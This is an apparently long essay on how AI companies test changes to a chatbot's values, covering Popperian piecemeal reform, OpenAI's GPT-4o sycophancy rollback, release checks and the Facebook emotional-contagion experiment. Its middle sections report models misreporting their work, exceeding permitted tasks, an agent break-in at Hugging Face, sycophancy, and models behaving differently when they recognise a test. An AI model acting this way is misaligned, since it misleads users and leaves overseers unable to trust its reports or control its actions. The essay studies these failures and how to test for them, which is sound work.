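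That remedy can detect changes in the model's answers, but not their effects on people's lives. Econlib borrows a distinction from the writer David Epstein between "kind" learning environments, where feedback is quick and accurate and the rules stay the same, and "wicked" ones, where feedback may be late, misleading or absent. A chatbot's developers face both. They can find out within hours whether an edit changed the model's answers, but the consequences for a family may take years to appear, and the company may never learn of them. Econlib adds that even good feedback is useless without an incentive to act on it. A company that sells subscriptions has a stronger incentive to fix advice that makes people cancel than advice that leaves them worse off but still subscribed.

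Alexander instead objects that small steps can leave a society stuck. He compares policies to positions in a mountain range, where height represents how well things are going. A reformer who only walks uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if a much higher mountain stands across the valley. Alexander thinks Popper offered a false choice between fixing one problem and rebuilding everything, and he recommends tackling sets of connected problems together. His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in postwar Britain.

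Here is how this might happen with the reconciliation update. Suppose that users' lives go as follows, on some agreed scale:

- with the present list of options, 50
- with encouragement alone, 40, because some people return to dangerous homes
- with a question about safety alone, 45, because users find it intrusive when it leads to nothing
- with both changes, 70

A company that tried one change at a time would reject both and never discover the best version.

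But Alexander's point supports greater breadth, not greater reach. To test two changes, the company can randomly assign a small number of users to four groups, one for each combination, and see which does best. Afisi defends a similar approach, arguing that reform of "many pieces at once" can still count as piecemeal if reformers use control groups or statistical methods to work out what each piece contributed. However, the number of groups needed to cover every combination doubles with each added change, so ten changes would need 1,024 groups. At some point the company has to test the package as a whole and accept that it won't know which parts worked.

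It also matters who suffers when a large change makes things worse before it makes them better. Alexander notes that both the New Deal and Attlee's reforms had enthusiastic public support. A company that expects its users to be worse off for a few months has no comparable mandate.

### Effects that only a large trial can show

Holists reply to Popper that small experiments prove little about society as a whole. Knowt's *Popper 1944*, student notes on one of his essays, summarises his answer that people learn a great deal from small trials, as a grocer does by opening a shop, but find it hard to learn from very big mistakes.

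This answer works well for shops but is incomplete for chatbots. In the reconciliation example, an estranged father may be asking the same model whether to write to his son, and encouragement could work very differently when both of them receive it. Even if every parent used the chatbot, only about 120 of the 12,000 weekly askers in a trial on a random 1 per cent of users would have a parent who was also in the trial, whereas a universal release would reach the parents of all of them. The company would therefore learn almost nothing from the trial about families in which both sides get the encouragement.

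Giving the change to everyone in one country would reveal such effects without exposing the rest of the world to it. The trial might still miss some effects, such as a gradual loss of variety in how different cultures deal with family quarrels. No limited trial can rule that out, so the best a company can do is expand slowly and keep the old version available.

### Wrongs that can't wait

Irzik thought piecemeal engineering was too slow for a country such as Turkey, where much needed to change. Afisi, who writes from Nigeria, says the same about Africa. A reformer who corrects one injustice at a time leaves people to suffer the others in the meantime.

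Popper had a fuller answer to this than his critics sometimes allow. He held that politics should reduce suffering before it tries to increase happiness, a position known as *negative utilitarianism*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his arguments was that people agree more easily about misery than about the ideal life. As a rough rule, then, if a model gives advice that nearly everyone recognises as harmful, the company should correct it quickly and for everybody.

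The reconciliation update doesn't clearly qualify under Popper's rule. Cornelissen quotes Popper's opinion that governments should mostly leave "higher" values to private choice, and family unity seems to be one of those. But a lonely parent or a regretful child is also suffering. Nobody can settle the case by Popper's rule without finding out how much misery each version of the advice causes, which is a reason to run a trial before a general release.

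### Whether people can read the results

Popper's method needs someone who can recognise a problem and tell whether a reform has solved it. Critics doubt that the public can do this, because many people know little about the policies they live under and interpret what they do know to fit what they already believe. Econlib raises a similar doubt about reformers, calling it a "heroic assumption" that they can separate causes from effects in something as complicated as a society.

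According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper valued democracy because it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and he preferred two-party systems partly because voters can see more easily whom to blame. Chatbot users have less information than voters. They usually don't know that the model's values have changed, and each of them sees only one answer and can't know how life would have gone with the other model's answer.

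Users need to understand much less in a randomised trial. The woman who asked about her father doesn't need to understand the experiment or have a theory of families. She only has to report, some months later, whether she is in touch with him and whether she feels safe, and someone else can compare the groups. Users' ignorance is therefore a stronger objection to relying on their feedback after a universal release than to running a small trial. The analysts can still be wrong about which facts matter, and they may work for the company whose update they are judging.

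### Competing models as parallel trials

Chatbots from different companies don't all give the same advice. It would be convenient if this variety could replace local trials, with each company testing its model's values on its own users while everyone else watched.

Competition provides some of what Popper wanted. Anyone can ask two models the question about a parent and compare the answers within a minute, while a voter can't compare two governments so easily. A user who dislikes one model's advice can switch to another. As long as the models differ, a mistake by one company doesn't reach everybody at once.

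However, the comparison between companies is a poor experiment. People choose their chatbots, so the users of a model popular with students will have different family outcomes from the users of one popular with retired people, even if both models give the same advice. The models also differ in tone, memory, price and many other ways, which makes it hard to tell which difference caused an outcome, the problem Popper raised. They may not even differ much in their values, since companies that train on similar text and reward the answers users like could easily arrive at the same errors. A trial on all of ChatGPT's users is also a large one.

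Companies could make the comparison more informative by publishing the date of every value change and asking a random sample of their users the same follow-up questions. Suppose one company starts to encourage reconciliation in March and its rivals do not. By September, the share of askers in touch with their parents has risen by 3 percentage points at that company and by 1 point at the others. A reasonable estimate of the effect is then 2 points, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way and no company altered anything else relevant in between. Companies that revise their models several times a year will rarely meet the second condition.

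## Testing a change before release: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can catch some bad value changes before they reach any user if it tests for the right things. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model and has since been retired. The update made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's checks, which included a randomised test on real users, had not stopped the release.

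### Four kinds of checks

Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. Staff often tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model, and then ran four kinds of checks on it.

They began with offline evaluations, fixed sets of questions that staff put to a model away from its users. These covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Offline evaluations are good at finding changes in values that somebody has thought to look for. A company could word the question about the estranged parent a hundred ways and count how often the old and new versions recommend reconciliation. But they miss changes that nobody wrote questions about, and single questions reveal little about how a model treats someone who talks to it every evening for a month.

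Next came spot checks by experts, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Experienced designers who know OpenAI's Model Spec talk at length with the new model and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. They can notice problems that aren't on any list, such as a slightly pushy tone. However, they are a small group of employees, and if none of them has ever had to leave a violent home, they may see nothing wrong when the model warmly suggests that a user call their father.

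Of OpenAI's checks, safety evaluations had the clearest power to block a launch. They mostly covered what a malicious user could do with the model and how it answered questions on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (invented facts), but used those results more to track progress than to block a release. For its most advanced models, it added tests of whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Such tests can reveal that a model helps with bombs, but a woman asking about her father isn't malicious, and the model could give her bad advice without breaking any safety rule.

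The last check was a small A/B test, in which randomly chosen users got the new model while others kept the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred when they saw both, and how people used the product. This was the only check that involved people with real problems. These measures can show whether people like an answer, but they are taken too early to show whether it was good for them. Heavier use is especially hard to interpret, because someone who comes back every night may be getting help or becoming dependent.

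### From launch to rollback

The April update included the reward signal from users' ratings and changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that all these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory, which lets the model draw on a user's earlier conversations, also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

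OpenAI tested the changes together, but none of its launch checks measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and company researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. The expert testers who tried the model hands-on didn't explicitly flag sycophancy either, as some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style. Some did report that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

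OpenAI then had to decide whether testers' vague unease should outweigh good evaluation scores and an A/B test in which users seemed to like the model. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. It watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

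Besides paying compliments, the new model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. A model like this has no steady view of families to apply to the question about a parent. It would tell a daughter who was furious with her father that she was right to cut him off. If she was lonely a week later, it would tell her that she was right to move back in, and she might well give both answers a thumbs-up.

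### Why a randomised test passed a worse model

Random assignment makes two groups of users alike on average, so a difference between them probably comes from the model, but that doesn't mean the difference matters. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

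Suppose a thousand people tell the old model they are about to send an angry message to a sister. It suggests waiting until morning, and 70 per cent of them approve. Another thousand tell the new model, which praises their honesty and helps them write the message, and 80 per cent approve. A month later, 20 per cent of the first group regret what they did, against 40 per cent of the second. The new model would still win an A/B test on approval by 10 points, and testing a million people in each group would only make the company more certain of that lead.

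OpenAI made the problem worse by using thumbs-up ratings to help train the model and then to help decide whether the training had worked. If flattery earns approval, training on approval produces more flattery, and a test that measures approval will count that flattery as an improvement. Measuring an outcome that played no part in training would have been a much better check.

Averages can hide a problem too. Suppose 98 per cent of conversations are ordinary, and approval in them rises from 80 to 82 per cent. In the other 2 per cent the user is in a crisis, and approval falls from 80 to 40 per cent. Overall approval still rises to just over 81 per cent. Even users in a crisis may be pleased with a sycophantic model, so looking at their conversations separately wouldn't help unless the company measured something other than approval.

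The programmer Simon Willison concluded on his blog that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That seems right about this launch, but it would make a poor general rule. When several testers try every update, somebody will often feel that something is off, and a company that stopped each time would also hold back good changes. Rather than launch or abandon the update, OpenAI could have delayed it for a week, asked the testers for the answers that had bothered them, and written a few hundred similar questions to see whether the new model behaved differently from the old one.

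### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give expert judgement more weight, check better whether models follow the Spec, and improve its offline and A/B tests. It would let some volunteers try new models early, announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

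OpenAI clearly did some of this. In the system card for GPT-5, the document that reports the model's safety tests, it gave results from a new offline test of sycophancy, on which the main version of GPT-5 did nearly three times better than the latest GPT-4o. The company also measured how often answers were sycophantic in early A/B tests, and preliminary figures showed a fall of 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying ones. These tests used the same randomised method as in April, but measured an outcome that did not depend on whether users were pleased.

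OpenAI also added harder, more realistic conversations to its tests for disallowed content. It acknowledged that recent models did almost perfectly on the standard test, which therefore no longer revealed small changes. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model, OpenAI estimated how often it would give disallowed answers in real use. OpenAI warned that people's conversations change over time and are hard to reconstruct faithfully, but said that in earlier research this approach could be used to predict whether a model would bring very large increases in disallowed answers.

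OpenAI took longer to address emotional subjects. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of October 2025. The company consulted more than 170 mental health experts for the update and afterwards reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer answers that fell short of its standards. New pre-release tests covered emotional reliance and signs of delusion or mania. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so error rates in these tests are higher than in ordinary use. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех* (2026) that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 followed OpenAI's rules for talking to teenagers, including those on emotional dependence, 91 to 94 per cent of the time, up from 77 to 80 per cent for GPT-6. These figures are OpenAI's own and do not measure effects on teenagers.

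The company has also published more about small updates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a full system card for an incremental update, with sections on mental health, hallucinations and deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for simulated mental health conversations, obeying restrictions and deceptive interactions, but none for sycophancy in its first nine chapters, though OpenAI may have tested for it under another name. In October 2026, after release, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for some users, so the new checks had not fully solved the problem.

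### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

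Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model completed complex tasks more reliably than its predecessor and was less prone to "laziness", the tendency to stop before a job is finished. A model that pushes through obstacles gets more done, but it is also more likely to use a tool or service that nobody authorised, and Jain said that the right balance is hard to find. OpenAI held this model back, whereas in April 2025 it had launched the GPT-4o update when faced with a similar choice between measured benefits and a worry about behaviour.

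That looks like OpenAI acting on its 2025 promise, though it also had stronger reasons for caution by then. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test that summer, and OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny. The fault was also much easier to demonstrate than bad personal advice, because testers can check a model's account of its work against a record of what it did, while they have no record of what would have been best for a family.

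Tests also tend to follow failures. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Within a month of GPT-6 Astra's release, however, OpenAI was shelving that model's successor, partly for exceeding its permissions, so a good result for one version may not carry over to the next.

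According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, keep the same base model for later versions, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. It released the next version on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. In the system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Problems with honest reporting were one reason OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1. OpenAI can thus cancel a release because of how a model behaves, but it doesn't always do so when behaviour gets somewhat worse.

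### How Anthropic checks behaviour

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a similar mix of checks. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists evidence from pilot use, an automated audit of behaviour, testing by outsiders, and studies of honesty and of whether the model follows Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. In such an audit, one AI model typically plays the user in long invented conversations and another scores the transcripts. This can cover far more situations than a few designers could and can reveal problems that appear only after many messages.

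Testing a model directly against a constitution suits value changes well because the company has to state which values it wants. But a high score only means that the model follows the document. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote that adult children should usually reconcile with their parents, a model could follow that rule perfectly even if the rule was bad for people.

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet by a wide margin, but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more harm when it behaves badly, even if it does so less often. A release decision therefore can't depend only on whether the new version makes fewer mistakes than the old one.

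Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment evaluation in 14 per cent of samples. Apollo couldn't rule out that the model behaved better in these tests than it would elsewhere. OpenAI saw more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

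### Checks for the reconciliation update

The update needs offline test questions written for its particular risks. Some should describe ordinary quarrels, where the company wants the model to give more encouragement. Others should describe violence, either openly or through hints, to check that the model gives none. A third set should ask about former husbands, friends and employers, to see whether the new attitude has spread to relationships the update wasn't meant to cover.

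The April failure suggests another test, in which the company could write 300 pairs of messages that give the same facts about a parent, one in an angry voice and the other in a guilty one. The model may reasonably change its tone between them, but if its advice keeps switching to match the user's mood, the update has made it sycophantic. In some longer simulated conversations, the user should mention a parent's violence only in the twelfth message, after the model has already encouraged a visit.

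Even with a clean score on these questions, the model could still give many people dangerous answers after release. If it gives none in 200 test conversations about violent parents, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. (A common rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of trials to get the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, assuming that the test conversations resemble real ones.) Suppose that 5 per cent of the 1.2 million people who ask each week, or 60,000, have a violent parent. At a rate of 1.5 per cent, the model would dangerously encourage 900 of them every week. Lowering that limit to 10 people a week would require 18,000 clean conversations, which is feasible for automated scoring but not for therapists reading one transcript at a time.

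The experts should instead read a sample, including cases that were difficult for the automated scorer. Family therapists and people who run refuges would be more likely than model designers to notice that an answer sounds like pressure. When one of them finds something slightly off, the company should write new test questions based on the objection and hold the release until it has the results. It should also write down in advance which results would block the update, such as any encouragement to visit a parent whom the user has described as violent, so that nobody can use good user ratings to justify launching anyway.

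The company should try the update on a small random group of users only after that. Thumbs-up ratings can show whether the new answers annoy people, but the main outcome should be users' own reports, some weeks later, of whether they feel safe and whether they regret what they did. The company should not train the model on these reports, or it will again be grading the model on something it trained the model to produce.

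## Randomised comparison or release to everyone: the Facebook study and the dispute after it

Some people find it more offensive to test a new answer on a small random group than to give it to everyone at once, even though the test seems more cautious. Technology companies learned this in 2014, when a scientific paper revealed that Facebook had altered what its users saw to study their emotions. The dispute that followed produced many of the arguments a company would have to answer if it tested a model's values on its users.

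### What Facebook did

Facebook's News Feed shows people what their friends have posted. Friends post far more than anyone can read, so an algorithm chooses what appears. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment that interfered with that choice for 689,003 people during one week in January 2012. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and his co-authors were at Cornell University. The three researchers wanted to know whether people catch emotions from reading posts, without meeting the person who wrote them. Some researchers suspected instead that reading about friends' happiness makes people feel worse about their own lives.

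One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. Each time someone opened the feed, every post of the relevant kind had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out, depending on the person's user ID. The omitted posts stayed on the friends' own pages and could appear in the feed later. Private messages were unaffected.

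Each experimental group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. The shares had to differ because 46.8 per cent of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4 per cent a negative one. Hiding a tenth of the positive posts therefore removed 4.68 per cent of the feed, while hiding a tenth of the negative posts removed 2.24 per cent. Without matching controls, the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of changing the feed's emotional content from the effect of showing fewer posts.

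They then counted the positive and negative words in people's own posts. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once, and together they wrote more than 122 million words.

| What the feed lacked | Positive words written | Negative words written | Total words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some positive posts | down 0.1 percentage points | up 0.04 points | down 3.3 per cent |
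| Some negative posts | up 0.06 points | down 0.07 points | down 0.3 per cent |

So people did catch emotions, but only slightly. The largest change in emotional wording was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call a fifth of a standard deviation small. The average person wrote about 200 words that week, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points means one fewer positive word for every five people.

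Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects matter at Facebook's scale, where the smallest effect they found would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. This is a fair point about word use, but word counts are a poor measure of harm. "I'm not happy" contains a positive word, and someone who feels much worse may write nothing at all. The average effect could also be tiny even if a few people, such as those with depression, were seriously affected, and Kramer and colleagues reported no attempt to exclude such people.

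### The complaints and the defence

*Emotional Contagion*, a section of the online social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes two main complaints: that participants had given no consent beyond accepting Facebook's terms of service, and that nobody outside the company had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics.

The researchers claimed in the paper itself that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data policy, as everyone does when they join. They added that software did all the counting, so no researcher read anybody's posts.

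The researchers told the journal that Cornell's ethics board had found the project outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Cornell later confirmed this. But Retraction Watch, a site that follows disputes over published research, quotes the paper's editor, Susan Fiske, as saying that the authors' letter had described a "pre-existing dataset". That phrase suggests that the Cornell researchers only analysed data Facebook already had, but the published paper credits all three authors with designing the research. Kramer also mentioned an internal review at Facebook but gave no details.

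The journal published an expression of concern within weeks but did not retract the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the American government's rules for research on people, and that the editors had thought it appropriate to publish the paper. He was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

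### Meyer's A/B illusion

Facebook constantly adjusts its feed algorithm, so users would have had an engineered feed even without the study. Suppose the company had believed that happy posts make people miserable and had quietly shown everyone fewer of them. Judging by the study's results, that would have made users slightly gloomier, and Facebook might never have found out. The change would probably also have caused much less outrage, because few people would have thought of it as an experiment.

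In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer argues that it is a mistake to be more suspicious of a company that randomises users between two conditions than of one that imposes either condition on everyone, untested. She calls this double standard the *A/B illusion*. She points out that regulators do not, and feasibly could not, require proof of safety before most innovations are released. She therefore thinks responsible companies should continuously test what they do, and are sometimes morally obliged to.

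Her reasoning is easy to apply to two versions of a model. If it would be acceptable to give everyone version A, and acceptable to give everyone version B, then it is acceptable to give some people A and others B in a test. Users haven't agreed to the test, but a general release would also happen without their agreement. The test also produces knowledge, which the general release may not.

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) gives an example close to a value change. The publisher Pearson Education randomly assigned schools to three versions of its software for mathematics and computer science. Two versions showed students encouraging messages as they worked on problems, and the third showed none. The company drew public criticism, although nobody seems to have objected to the previous software, which also had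 no messages. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had trusted its instincts instead of running the experiment, it might well have given every school a worse version.

### Whether people really object to experiments

Meyer and colleagues looked for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. Some participants read that he prints the precautions on every doctor's badge, and others that he hangs a poster of them in every treatment room. Others read that he runs an experiment, randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. Each participant rated one decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 3.93 for the badge, 4.35 for the poster and 2.74 for the experiment.

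The pattern recurred in most of the other subjects the researchers tested, though it was usually weaker. For policies meant to get employees to save for retirement, 19 per cent of participants objected to each policy and 37 per cent objected to an experiment comparing the two. The researchers found no clear effect for a basic income. Doctors and other healthcare workers reacted much as the public did.

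The researchers also analysed the reasons people gave in four of the studies. Of those who rated an experiment, 18 per cent complained that nobody had asked or told the patients, but fewer than 1 per cent of those who rated a policy made the same complaint. About a quarter of those who rated an experiment objected to experimenting itself, for example by writing that the director was "playing with lives". Only one of the 791 people who rated a policy said anything similar, although the policies were just as untested. Telling participants that everyone would later get whichever option worked better made almost no difference to the ratings.

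Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition* (2019), which reports six studies of corporate experiments. Participants judged either a change of policy or an experiment that tested it. In one preregistered study (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2018), they answered the question "Is it okay for Amazon to do this?" When people accepted all the policies in an experiment, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they rejected one of the policies, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy on its own.

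In *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, an interview published by his business school, Esade, Simonsohn suggests that people object to an experiment when they object to the policy it tests. They don't mind an employer testing a payment for going to the gym on half its staff, because they don't mind the payment itself, but they dislike a test of fining staff who stay away because they dislike the fine. On this view, Facebook's mistake was to make people's feeds sadder, and doing that to every user would have been worse.

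The two teams then argued about which comparison shows an aversion to experiments. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, imagine a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30 per cent of people can't eat dairy and a different 30 per cent can't eat peanuts, 30 per cent will object to each version, but 60 per cent will object to a random choice between them, even though nobody dislikes experiments. The proper comparison is therefore between the experiment and the option each person likes least.

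Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate how the same person would have rated both policies. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies in each pair, used the correlation between those ratings to pair up the original ones, and found that the aversion disappeared in seven subject areas. The experiments received an average rating of 3.48, and the least-liked policies 3.44. Dietvorst and colleagues also criticised the design of the hospital scenario, because only the director who runs an experiment visibly withholds a reminder that might save a life, and he gives no reason.

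Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, a team that included Meyer, settled the statistical point by asking 1,955 people to rate all three options side by side. Here is how the experiment fared against each person's least-liked policy, on the same scale from 1 to 5:

| Decision | Least-liked policy | Experiment | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked it worst |
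|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety reminders | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood pressure drug at a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic tests for consumers | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement savings | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Design of self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

People rated the experiment lower than the least-liked policy in four cases out of five. Across all five, 24 per cent of people called the experiment inappropriate but objected to neither policy. Opinion was split, though, and in the drug case most people thought the experiment was the best of the three options, even though its average rating was the lowest.

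Mazar and colleagues ran a direct replication and six variations, and concluded that experiment aversion is neither generalisable nor robust. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023), Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli replied that the direct replication reproduced the effect perfectly and that the variations changed the original scenarios in several ways.

Both teams' results support the view that testing a bad policy makes an experiment bad. Heck's figures suggest that a substantial minority also dislikes some experiments for other reasons, though its size depends on the case and the wording. None of these scenarios involved a chatbot's advice about family, so a company can't use them to predict how its users would react. Surveys also can't show whether the people who object are right.

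Some people who object to an experiment may be responding sensibly to the experimenter's apparent uncertainty. Dietvorst and colleagues note that in Meyer's drug scenario only the doctor who runs a trial seems unsure how to treat his patients. If OpenAI announced that it was testing two kinds of advice about parents, users would learn that the company didn't know which was better. The company would know just as little if it released one version to everyone, but it would have no reason to say so. If people are outraged only by announced tests, companies have an incentive not to disclose their uncertainty.

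### What a comparison would gain

In the reconciliation example, the first argument for a randomised comparison is that it exposes fewer people. On the invented figures used earlier, a four-week trial on 1 per cent of the people who ask would change about 960 decisions, while giving everyone the new answer for the same four weeks would change 96,000.

The larger benefit comes from learning which answer is better. Suppose the encouragement is equally likely to leave 3,000 more families a week better off or 3,000 more worse off. If the company releases it to everyone for a year, it has an even chance of helping or harming 156,000 families, so the expected gain is zero. If it runs the four-week trial first, it helps or harms only 120 families during the trial. It can then release the update for the remaining 48 weeks if the results are good, helping 144,000 families, or drop it if they are bad.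 This raises the expected gain to about 72,000 families.

This calculation supports Meyer, but it assumes that the trial's result is correct and that the company acts on it. If the trial provides no information, the expected gain returns to zero.

### Tests that serve the company

A trial can also be worse than uninformative. Suppose the company measures how long people talk to the model, and the harmful version keeps them talking longer because they come back every night to discuss the quarrels it has revived. The company would then release the update if it harms families and drop it if it helps them. On the same figures, the expected result is a loss of about 72,000 families, worse than deciding by coin toss. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had this kind of fault, because users liked the sycophantic answers.

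Meyer's argument works for any test that measures what matters to the people in it, but companies often run tests for other purposes. Kramer and colleagues describe their experiment as one of Facebook's tests of whether emotional posts are more engaging. Facebook depends on people posting, so the most useful result for the company may have been that users wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words when some positive posts were missing. The main outcome of a test of a model's values should therefore be one that the company would be willing to defend to the users in the test, and that could go against the company's commercial interest.

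Private results weaken the case further, since users bear the risk while only the company learns anything. KevinMD (2014), a medical blog, pointed out that Facebook drew criticism because it asked a general scientific question and published the answer. Tests that only help a company make money get much less scrutiny, although they are probably riskier for users and less useful to society. If Facebook had kept its results secret, there would have been no scandal, and no one else would have learned that a happier feed doesn't make people sadder on average.

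A company that tests encouragement to reconcile would learn something that competitors, family therapists and the public want to know. If it publishes only favourable results, a rival could repeat the failed trial on another 48,000 people. The company could prevent this by promising, before the trial begins, to publish whatever it finds, with little downside beyond some embarrassment.

### Equipoise about a drug and about a value

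Medical researchers require *equipoise*, real uncertainty among informed people about which of two options is better, before they assign patients at random. Meyer and colleagues accept that many ethicists would condemn a trial that gave some patients a treatment already known to be worse than the care they could get elsewhere.

Equipoise can exist even when an individual doctor prefers one treatment, as long as informed doctors in general are divided. The same applies to companies. A product team nearly always believes its update is an improvement, but that belief is weak evidence. Heck and colleagues describe many untested policies as "a shot in the dark based on the highest-paid person's opinion".

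It is harder to say whether equipoise can exist about a value. People may be unsure what encouragement will lead to, such as how many users will regret contacting a parent or be hurt. That uncertainty can be equipoise in the ordinary medical sense, and a trial can reduce it. People may also disagree about what matters. A therapist may think that mending 50 families justifies one frightening visit, while someone who runs a refuge thinks that no number would. Neither is uncertain, so this is not equipoise, and they might disagree just as much after a trial that measured every outcome accurately.

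The company can find out which kind of disagreement it has by asking such people, before the trial, what result would change their minds. Suppose the therapist would give up on the update if more than 1 in 500 of the people it encouraged were later hurt, and the refuge worker would accept it if fewer than 1 in 5,000 were. They would still disagree about a rate between those two, but a higher or lower one would settle the matter for both. If neither can name such a result, a trial would not resolve their dispute, and the company shouldn't claim that it will.

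A person can also be unsure about a value, for instance about how much family loyalty should count against a wish for peace. Dewey would say that she can learn more by living with one answer and then another. This learning takes years and depends on her own reflection, so a four-week test on strangers is a poor substitute.

Equipoise can hold for users on average but fail for some of them. Informed people may disagree about whether to encourage someone who has quarrelled over money, but hardly anyone thinks it wise to encourage a user who has just described being beaten. The company should therefore require equipoise separately for each group of users it can identify.

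When users have a clear preference, letting them choose is better than assigning them at random or giving everyone the same default. Meyer and colleagues mention the historic trial that compared removing the whole breast with removing only the tumour. Even if doctors can't say which operation is more effective, a woman may reasonably care which one she has and refuse to be assigned at random. A user who asks about her father may likewise know whether she wants to hear the case for making up with him or a plain list of options. The model can ask her, whereas a hospital can't always ask patients about a poster or a badge.

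### Two people, two moral answers

Suppose two women ask a model the same question on the same evening. It urges one to call her father and gives the other a neutral list, only because they were randomly assigned to different versions. Many people would find this unfair in a way that testing two shades of blue on a button isn't.

Part of the worry is that one of the two women may end up worse off. That objection is weak if the company doesn't know which answer is better, because each woman had the same chance of getting the better one. Giving everyone the encouragement would treat the two women equally only by exposing both to the same possible mistake.

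A better version of the objection is about respect. A judge who tossed a coin to choose between lenient and severe sentencing principles would wrong defendants, even if both principles were defensible, because defendants are entitled to his reasons. Encouraging reconciliation implies that there are reasons to favour it. If the company's model gives the opposite advice to someone in the same position, the company can't claim to stand behind both.

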